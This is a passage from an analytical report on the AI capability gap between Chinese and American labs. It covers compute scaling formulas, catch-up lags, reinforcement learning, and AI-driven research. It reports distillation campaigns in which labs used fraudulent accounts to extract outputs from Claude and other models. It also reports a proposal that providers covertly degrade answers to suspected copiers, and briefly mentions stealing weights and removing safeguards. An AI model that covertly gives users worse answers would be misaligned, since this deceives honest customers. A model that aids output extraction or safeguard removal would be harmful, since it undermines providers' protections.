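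The formula predicts how well a model guesses the next token, not how well it does the tasks users pay for. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, such as the loss, from capabilities, such as solving programming problems. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability can appear abruptly, at a point that is hard to predict from the loss. The formula also assumes that a lab has enough good data and engineers who can keep a very large training run going.

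Broad benchmarks offer a more direct link between compute and ability. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, assume in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Better algorithms raise b. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates k at about 6.5 from Epoch AI's data. Ten times the compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points, whatever the lab's starting budget.

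That figure may be too high. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the figure were right, that growth alone should add more than 10 points a year. But models that don't reason before answering improved by only 6 points a year, and some of that gain came from better algorithms. At that pace, a tenfold increase in compute is worth at most 9 points.

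### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The frontier has risen faster, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem in text before they answer, which they learn to do largely through reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, though reasoning models also cost much more to run.

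Reinforcement learning follows a different curve from pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), model the share of tasks that a model solves with an S-shaped formula:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling for that training method. M is the compute that takes the model halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how steep the curve is. A hypothetical model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 70%, with B and M both equal to 1, solves 45% of tasks after one unit of compute, 65% after ten and 69.5% after a hundred. A lab with ten units is 20 points ahead of a lab with one. If both labs get ten times as much compute, the lead shrinks to 4 points.

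A ceiling like this helps followers, but only on one set of tasks and with one method. The leader can move on to harder tasks or find a method with a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot. A lab with few chips may choose the wrong method because it can't run the larger experiment that would reveal the mistake.

Many labs may never get near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the curve usually flattens only at budgets most labs cannot reach. Below those budgets, a simpler rule works, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount. Both the curve and the simpler rule fitted past results almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning, so a forecast for a tenfold increase deserves little trust.

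The gains from reinforcement learning may also have come unusually fast at first. A lab that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches half, it can grow little faster than the whole budget. For this reason, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured in hours of human work by the research organisation METR. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year at the time of the post, up from threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 still show the ECI frontier rising in a straight line.

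The early phase suited followers because nobody had yet spent much compute on the new method. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1, its first reasoning model. Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security* that R1 performed about as well as o1 and came out little more than four months later. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

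Compute can improve a model's answers after training too, as the effort settings of Claude Opus 5.5 show. A lab with a weaker model can let it think for longer or run more copies of it. Estimates reported by Cunningham and colleagues imply that one ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more compute at this stage. A lab 8 points behind would therefore need between three and eleven times as much compute to do the same work. The estimates are from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, so the range is very rough. But a lab that is short of chips would find it hard to supply the extra compute.

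### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

Suppose that the leading lab's compute grows g-fold every year and that a follower always has 1/R as much. The follower will reach the leader's present level after T years, when its own growth has made up for the ratio:

g^T = R, so T = ln R ÷ ln g

If the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower and both labs' compute grows fourfold a year, the follower is ln 10 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years behind, or about 20 months.

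Better algorithms shorten the lag if both labs adopt them at the same time. If these algorithms make each unit of compute three times as productive every year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the lag falls to about 11 months. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, but with faster growth it reaches the leader's old level sooner.

Current growth is faster than in this example. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. The labs' budgets are consistent with that. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to roughly tripling its own in 2026. A dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so those budgets should buy between 4.5 and 6 times as much compute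 as the year before.

The rate of software progress, which includes better training data as well as better algorithms, is much less certain. Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates it at threefold a year for pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because labs no longer publish how much compute they use, and partly because the usual statistical methods wrongly assume that every lab has equally good software at any given time.

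The table applies these rates to a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly software progress | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | none | 20 months |
| 4× | 3× | 11 months |
| 5× | none | 17 months |
| 5× | 2× | 12 months |
| 5× | 3× | 10 months |
| 5× | 10× | 7 months |
| 5× | 50× | 5 months |

The lag is less sensitive to the compute ratio. With fivefold growth in compute and tenfold software progress, tripling the ratio from 6 to 18 raises the lag from 5.5 months to 9. DeepSeek, with a ratio of 39, should be 11 months behind. ByteDance's Seed, with a ratio of 4, should be about four months behind and well ahead of every other Chinese lab. But Moonshot had the best Chinese model in the autumn of 2026, so the formula leaves out a lot that affects how far behind an individual lab is.

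As a rough check, if a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute scores 9 to 15 ECI points lower, and the frontier gains 14 points a year, that lab should lag by 8 to 13 months.

Labs' compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could still take a larger share. But the compute in newly sold chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Labs have also increased their training compute by running the chips for longer, and Epoch AI expects that to stop being worthwhile at around nine months per run, which frontier labs should reach by about 2027. If growth in compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the lag in the tenfold row would rise from 7 months to nearly 9. The difference in ability would stay the same, because it depends on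 the ratio of the labs' compute, but the follower would take longer to reach the leader's current ability.

### Why the measured lag is short

Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's data through 2025. The best open-weight models have trailed by about four months in 2026, and Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind at launch. These lags are much shorter than the 17 months that compute growth alone would imply. The formula gives exactly seven months with Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, but the match is weak evidence because that guess is so uncertain that the formula could also have matched a lag of five or twelve months.

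Followers may benefit from faster software progress than leaders do. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate is based on models released between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, a lab could match a model trained with ten times its compute within 7 to 10 months, even if its own compute never grew. Some of the efficient models behind this estimate may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so the figure probably includes copying as well as better methods.

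A Chinese lab could also use its chips more efficiently than the leader does. If compute grows fivefold a year and software progress is tenfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to get 2.3 times as much out of each chip to be only 4.5 months behind. That would reduce the leader's effective compute advantage from 10 times to about 4.3 times. With threefold software progress, the lab would need to get 3.6 times as much out of each chip. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would be enough in either case, even if the Chinese lab's algorithms were no better than the leader's.

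The compute ratio for a single model may also be smaller than ten, since a lab can put an unusually large share of its chips into one training run. The leaders don't always use their full advantage either. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, although OpenAI used only around a fifth as much compute to train it. Measurement may explain some of the difference, because Chinese models have done worse on newer and harder tests than on familiar ones.

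Secrecy works in the opposite direction. The formula assumes that followers get each software improvement immediately. If they get it s years late, and software improves a-fold a year, the lag becomes:

T = (ln R + s × ln a) ÷ ln(g × a)

If ideas take six months to reach Chinese labs, the lag in the tenfold row rises from 7 months to nearly 11. The measured lags are much shorter than that, so either ideas reach Chinese labs quickly or something else makes up for the delay.

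### Who gains from better algorithms

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach each year, so more organisations can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. Labs with large budgets also benefit from this, so they can reach new levels of performance first while followers reach the old ones.

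Suppose that a tenfold increase in effective compute always adds 15 points, and that a leader at 165 points has ten times as much as a follower at 150. If both adopt a tenfold improvement in software, the follower rises to 165, where the leader was, but the leader rises to 180, so the gap is still 15 points. A Chinese model that matches last winter's best American model therefore doesn't by itself show that China is overtaking the United States.

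The gap closes when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have barely improved accuracy since. AI models may hit similar limits on many everyday tasks, and Chinese labs could then match American ones on those tasks while still trailing on the hardest problems. Pilz and colleagues also point out that large investors have tended to increase their budgets faster than everyone else and may keep their best methods to themselves, both of which widen the gap.

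This account assumes that a better algorithm helps all labs by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested that by training small language models with two designs, the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the Transformer, which nearly all language models use today. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gave a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between parameters and data, which also helps more at large scale, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and all the other improvements they counted multiplied it by 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of the total gain. Total progress since 2012 might have been only about 20-fold on a tiny training budget, compared with more than 3,000-fold at the 2023 level.

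Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large labs have gained more from algorithms than small labs have. Their evidence is suggestive, but they extrapolated from very small models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in data on published models and found it negligible. Epoch AI thinks scale and better data both matter. Labs used to train on raw web text and now use heavily filtered and often synthetic data, but Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of this change.

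Chinese and American labs all use Transformers now, so this improvement no longer separates them. But the finding affects the lag formula. If much of what looks like software progress is a by-product of larger training runs, a follower gets less of it for a given budget, so the software term shrinks and the predicted lag moves back towards 17 months. Copying, or the Chinese labs' own methods, would then have to explain more of the difference between the predicted and measured lags.

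### Training runs, experiments and customers

How long a training run would take shows what a lab can do with its fleet. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows how long such runs would take if a lab used every chip it has for 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of peak speed, as in the earlier example of Kimi K2:

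| Fleet | H100e | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 88,000 | 9 months | 17 months |
| Average of top five Chinese developers | 325,000 | 2.3 months | 4.7 months |
| ByteDance's Seed | 875,000 | 26 days | 53 days |
| Average of top five American developers | 3,400,000 | 7 days | 14 days |

On paper, most of the leading Chinese developers could therefore carry out a run of this size, and 8-bit arithmetic could halve the times. In practice, a lab cannot devote its whole fleet to one run, and a fleet of mixed chips in several countries would be much slower. An American lab could finish the run with a small part of its fleet and use the rest for other work.

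CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can therefore match the largest American training runs by concentrating enough good chips in one lab. CSIS expects this approach to fail once a single model needs millions of chips, which it thinks could happen by 2030. If training runs grow fivefold each year, a run of 10²⁷ operations will be followed a year later by one of 5 × 10²⁷, which would occupy the average Chinese fleet in the table for nearly two years.

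RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar point about whole economies. A country with a tenth of the compute can train a competitive model and still be unable to support as many leading labs, serve as many customers or run as many AI workers. Similarly, a manufacturer with few production lines can make one excellent product but cannot make many products or supply a large market. RAND also forecast in May 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They did not on the ECI, but the argument doesn't depend on that forecast.

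Most of a lab's research compute goes to experiments and other work before the final run. Labs need large experiments because small ones can mislead them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An idea can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Reasoning training probably wouldn't have helped a model as weak as GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models might have given it up. Denain and Wu point out that experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time. Spending on experiments therefore overstates how many operations they involve.

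### AI that does AI research

Labs increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones. This creates a loop in which a more capable model speeds up research, research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop could keep accelerating without any more chips or people. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

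return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The return to research, for instance, compares the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency with that of research effort. From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the product exceeds one if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work imply about 9%. The loop therefore seems to have about 60% of the strength needed to reach that threshold.

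A loop below the threshold still helps whoever runs it. If each improvement leads to another 60% as large, the total approaches 2.5 times the original improvement as the effect dies out. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising recently, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Some direct evidence shows faster research. METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and, according to a summary on the website Globaia, concluded that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A speed-up of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The gain came mainly from AI that assists researchers, since models could not yet contribute very significantly on their own to the most important parts of training. When METR included other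 labs' models in the comparison, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic had been behind the frontier in 2025 and was partly catching up.

The loop could widen a lead because a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas, and because it has better models to do the work. If each ECI point adds 9% to research productivity, a lab that relies on its own models and trails by 8 points is about half as productive at research as the leader, even with equal numbers of people and chips. Chinese labs can reduce this disadvantage if they get access to American models.

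Suppose the leader's software then improved 20-fold a year and the follower's tenfold, with no leaks between them. A tenfold gap in effective compute would grow to 40-fold in two years, even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. At 15 points for each factor of ten, the capability gap would grow from 15 points to 24. Egan, who recommends stronger enforcement of export controls, expects a self-reinforcing cycle of this kind to make it ever harder for other countries to catch up. In July 2025 Egan thought the capability gap should widen if current trends held, but a year later it had, if anything, narrowed.

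### Diminishing returns and the supply of ideas

Research usually gets harder as a field advances. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues note the same pattern in past data on software and AI algorithms. Some improvements also have a hard limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI research can't make it more than twice as fast. AI might therefore produce a burst of progress on such problems, after which progress stalls on the parts of research where AI helps less, and followers would have time to catch up if the leader stalled first.

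More AI researchers do not necessarily produce proportionally more research either. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI (summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*), Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers. That would reduce the benefit of a tenfold lead in chips.

Some evidence also suggests that good ideas and data can matter more than scale. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason. It also considers Grok 3, Grok 4 and probably ByteDance's Doubao Pro inefficient for their size, which suggests that extra chips cannot make up for weaker methods.

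The disagreement is mainly about whether a lab can replace experiments with better researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. If skilled people can tell from a few small tests which ideas will succeed, a Chinese lab with a tenth of the compute could compete in research. If they need large experiments, the lab will be able to test far fewer ideas than its rivals, however good its researchers are.

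## Copying stronger models, and access to data

Chinese labs trail the frontier by fewer months than their compute would suggest, and many people in American industry and government attribute this to copying stronger models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of making this the core of their AI development. If the agencies are right, the Chinese labs' success with few chips is a poor guide to how they would do with many, because a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. There is good evidence that Chinese labs copied, but much less evidence about how much it helped them.

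### What the student receives

In distillation, a lab trains one model, the student, on material from a stronger one, the teacher. In the classic version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and thousands of other tokens the rest. Training then adjusts the student to reduce this quantity, summed over all tokens:

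classic loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × ln p_student(token)

The student learns that Canberra is right, and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Toronto. A lab generally can't see these probabilities for a rival's closed model. It sees only the word the teacher wrote, so the formula shrinks to:

loss on text = −ln p_student(Canberra)

Training on a teacher's text uses the same loss as pretraining, with that text in place of the web's. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation. Each example carries less information than in classic distillation, so the student needs more examples.

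A teacher model's answers show the student model what a good response looks like. The teacher's reasoning is more valuable because it shows how to reach one, but American labs usually hide most of it. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which provides a signal for reinforcement learning, or write new tasks for the student to practise on. American labs use distillation too, mostly to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

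Distillation saves a lot of human work. *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on the later stages of training, lists a public set of reasoning examples with 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, a teacher model could write that much for about $250,000. Paying people $50 an hour to write the examples, at an hour each, would cost $60 million.

Copying a stronger model does not replace pretraining. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on about 1,500 times as many tokens as that set contains, and a lab without a capable base model would gain little from copying a stronger one. Copying saves compute after pretraining, by shortening reinforcement learning and reducing the number of failed experiments.

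### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it told a US House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, and it linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees, as The News reported. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that the memo also covered other Chinese companies and university labs.

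On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a June letter, described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), it accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had yet seen. Anthropic named seven labs in a longer report on 10 September, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

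| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the lab sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 (February) | Reasoning, grades, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million (February) | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million (February) | Coding agents and their use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (June), 151 million (September) | Reasoning |

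The June figure for Alibaba comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* and covers about six weeks from April to June. The September figure is five times higher, perhaps because Anthropic looked at a longer period or found more accounts.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a Shanghai lab, of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data.

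China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). The commerce ministry said they had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). None of the three labs that Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper did interview Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian defends distillation more than he denies the accusations, saying that the whole industry uses it and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder".

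The evidence that copying took place is fairly strong. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it watched MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish its records, so outsiders can't check these claims, but OpenAI reported similar activity on its own systems. Some Chinese models also call themselves Claude, which is consistent with the other evidence but proves little by itself, because text written by Claude is common on the web.

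Some details in the agencies' account can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek took data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But three of those models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, and most of the others came out after R1. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both V3 and R1, which could explain some of the mismatch.

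The accusers also have interests in the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these labs, and Anthropic also argued for export controls on AI chips in its February post, as Fudan University (2026) pointed out. Anthropic has faced complaints about its own data too. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

### How much copying helped

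The scale of the campaigns mainly shows how much the labs wanted the data, though the agencies infer from their scale and sophistication that copying is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot by February, and Alibaba later had far more than either, yet Moonshot built the strongest Chinese models of 2026. These counts leave out whatever Anthropic missed and everything the labs took from other companies, so they can't be used to rank the labs precisely. But they do suggest that the volume of copying doesn't explain Moonshot's lead.

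A single training example can also take many exchanges. If a coding agent needs 50 exchanges to finish a task, MiniMax's 13 million would make about 260,000 worked examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 look small for any purpose. If DeepSeek used each exchange to grade one attempt at a task, with 16 attempts per task, it could cover fewer than 10,000 tasks once.

Lambert leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops open models. He thinks such small numbers had little effect. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that labs now distil during reinforcement learning and that this matters more and more. Lambert replies in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders at the scale of reinforcement learning, and that grading by a model is too unreliable to give a large gain.

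According to Lambert, distillation matters most in supervised fine-tuning, an early step after pretraining in which a model learns to imitate good examples. The datasets for this step have typically contained around a million prompts. Distillation is especially useful when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as the physics problems in CritPt. After that, the lab still has to filter data, generate more and do a great deal of reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as labs put more compute into reinforcement learning.

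The S-shaped formula for reinforcement learning shows why this is plausible. The earlier hypothetical model starts at 20% of tasks, has a ceiling of 70% and reaches 65% after ten units of compute. Suppose that copying raises only its starting point, to 50%. It would then reach 65% after about three units. After a hundred units, however, it would score 69.8%, compared with 69.5% without copying. A head start therefore helps a lab a lot when it has little compute for reinforcement learning, but the advantage almost disappears as that compute grows.

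The dispute is clearest over Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher model. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, according to scaling01. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have pretrained a model that large before Fable 5's release, so Fable 5 could have contributed only to the last stages of training. Older Claude models could have contributed more.

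Lambert also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams working on open reasoning data have had trouble switching to stronger teachers. MiniMax evidently thought a newer teacher was worth having, but Anthropic could not see whether it helped.

scaling01 looked for the effect in the pace of progress. Between August and October 2025, Chinese labs began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, although they had less compute. Distillation could explain that, but so could a test that rewards targeted practice, a lucky stretch, or the choice to look only at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without, and only the labs themselves could do that at full scale.

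This evidence best supports modest claims about how much copying helped. Just Security concludes that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", and Anthropic wrote in February that they depended "in significant part" on American models. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving in compute is consistent with both. The evidence does not show that copying was the main source of Chinese progress, partly because more efficient methods could also explain it.

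### Countermeasures

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo on distillation. According to ASIS International, he warned that copied models can *appear* to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. By May a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject. But at the end of June export controls still did not cover distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*), and Anthropic was asking Congress to make clear that it is illegal.

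The labs have taken their own steps against copying. Anthropic has built software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests. The company also checks some types of customer more strictly and shares what it finds with other labs and cloud companies. It is trying to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers.

The security agencies recommended similar measures in September. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reported that they also made a more unusual recommendation, that companies subtly alter their answers without telling the user when they strongly suspect copying. This could spoil the student model's training data, and the lab would find it hard to tell which examples were bad. It would also harm any honest customer whom a company wrongly suspected, who would not know to complain.

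Opinions differ on whether the United States could stop distillation and how much that would slow Chinese labs. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it ended both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. An essay in the newsletter Interconnected predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Uren doubts that the United States could stop distillation.

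The results so far don't settle the matter. In November, Ahmed reported that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months, citing the crackdown but also export controls, which tightened at about the same time. Chinese labs can also learn from one another's open-weight models, and each strong one makes access to Claude or GPT a little less necessary. Kimi K3's weights, for example, are public, so any lab with enough hardware can read its reasoning in full and use its probabilities for classic distillation.

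### Copying and the frontier

If copying saves compute, a lab needs much less compute to catch up with the leader than to overtake it. Suppose that copying cuts the compute needed to match an existing model to a fifth, and that a Chinese lab has a tenth of the leader's compute. The lab then has half of what it needs to match the leader's current model, so doubling its compute relative to the leader's would let it catch up, apart from the time that copying takes. To build the next model as early as the leader does, the lab couldn't rely on copying and would need as much compute as the leader, which is another fivefold increase.

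Copying stronger models makes approaching the frontier look easier than leading would be, but it does not prevent a lab from leading. Anthropic, which has been the most persistent in accusing Chinese labs of copying, agrees. It describes them as having "world-class, innovative talent" and writes that without limits on chips, China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI.

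Reinforcement learning is one way for a student model to surpass its teacher. When a program checks the student's answers, the student can find solutions that the teacher never produced. DeepMind's AlphaGo started by imitating the moves of strong human players of the board game Go, then improved by playing against itself and beat one of the best players in the world in 2016. A language model could do the same in mathematics or coding, where a computer can check the results. But the leading lab can use reinforcement learning too, with a better base model and more chips, so a shortage of compute still holds the follower back.

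Labs outside China copy too, including some that do serious research of their own. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, reports that the US lab Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it. This was legal because Moonshot had released the model's weights openly, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid the equivalent use of GPT or Claude. American labs also read the papers that Chinese labs publish.

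Followers would have an advantage even without distillation. The leader shows which capabilities are possible and roughly which approaches work, so others waste less effort on dead ends. scaling01 lists this among the explanations for China's progress. This explanation counts against the charge that Chinese labs only copy outputs, but it doesn't support the argument that they will catch up, because this advantage, like distillation, runs out at the frontier.

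Stealing a model's weights would be a separate and much larger shortcut. The parameters of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A thief would have the frontier model without doing any pretraining, and could train it further, remove its safeguards or distil it in the classic way. A thief could also steal models that a lab has not released. The thief would still need many chips to serve the model to users, and would not automatically get the data, code and experience needed to build its successor. Weight theft could therefore let a lab catch up suddenly, but it would fall behind again with the victim's next model unless it could keep up. The distillation accusations in 2026 concerned outputs, not stolen weights.

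### Other sources of data

Anthropic credits Chinese labs with "plenty of data", while scaling01 thinks American labs have more. The answer depends on the kind of data.

Web text gives neither side much of an advantage. In Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many labs use, a little over 40% of pages are in English and about 5% are in Chinese. Chinese labs can download the English pages as easily as American labs. Much Chinese text is inside closed apps such as Tencent's WeChat, where neither American labs nor most Chinese ones can collect it.

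Records of how people use a model show which tasks matter to them and where the model fails. The leading American labs do much more business than the Chinese start-ups, so they probably see far more professional work. ByteDance and Alibaba have many users, but Moonshot and DeepSeek give up some of this data by publishing their weights. A company that runs K3 on its own machines doesn't have to send Moonshot any data. Anthropic's September report alleges that some Chinese labs fed their own users' conversations into Claude. If so, those labs had real tasks from their users but lacked good enough answers to them.

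Labs also need training environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might contain a faulty program, the tools to repair it and a hidden test of the repair. Lambert says good prompts, especially those with carefully designed environments, are now often the hardest part of the data to get. American labs pay specialist companies and large numbers of experts to write them.

Chinese labs could do the same, and skilled work costs less in China. Interconnected points out that data work has low margins and few barriers to entry, and expects Chinese suppliers to meet the demand. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that distillation had let Chinese labs avoid investing in their own data pipelines. A crackdown on distillation could therefore push them to build the data industry they had put off, which would slow them at first but make them less dependent on distillation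 later.

China's clearest data advantage is in data from the physical world. It installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and several cities have opened centres where people guide humanoid robots through everyday tasks to record the movements. Interconnected rates Xiaomi's data from its devices and ByteDance's video at least as highly as Apple's and Google's data. This data should help most with robots and video models. But many factory robots repeat one fixed routine, so even years of records may contain little that is new. It is also unclear how much any of this data would improve a language model at research or coding.

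Chinese rules place some limits on training data. Since 2023, developers of public AI services have had to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal data. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, including forbidden political content. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for politically safe answers to sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. American labs face less political filtering, but copyright lawsuits cost them more.

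The Chinese government also tries to increase the supply of data. It created a National Data Administration in 2023 to get public bodies and companies to share and trade their data, and it supports centres where workers label data for AI. These shared records could be valuable for models that work in hospitals, factories or local government. They are less relevant to expert questions and scientific research tasks, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was furthest behind in the autumn of 2026. To improve on those, a lab mostly needs specialists who can write hard problems and check the answers.

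## Talent and efficient algorithms

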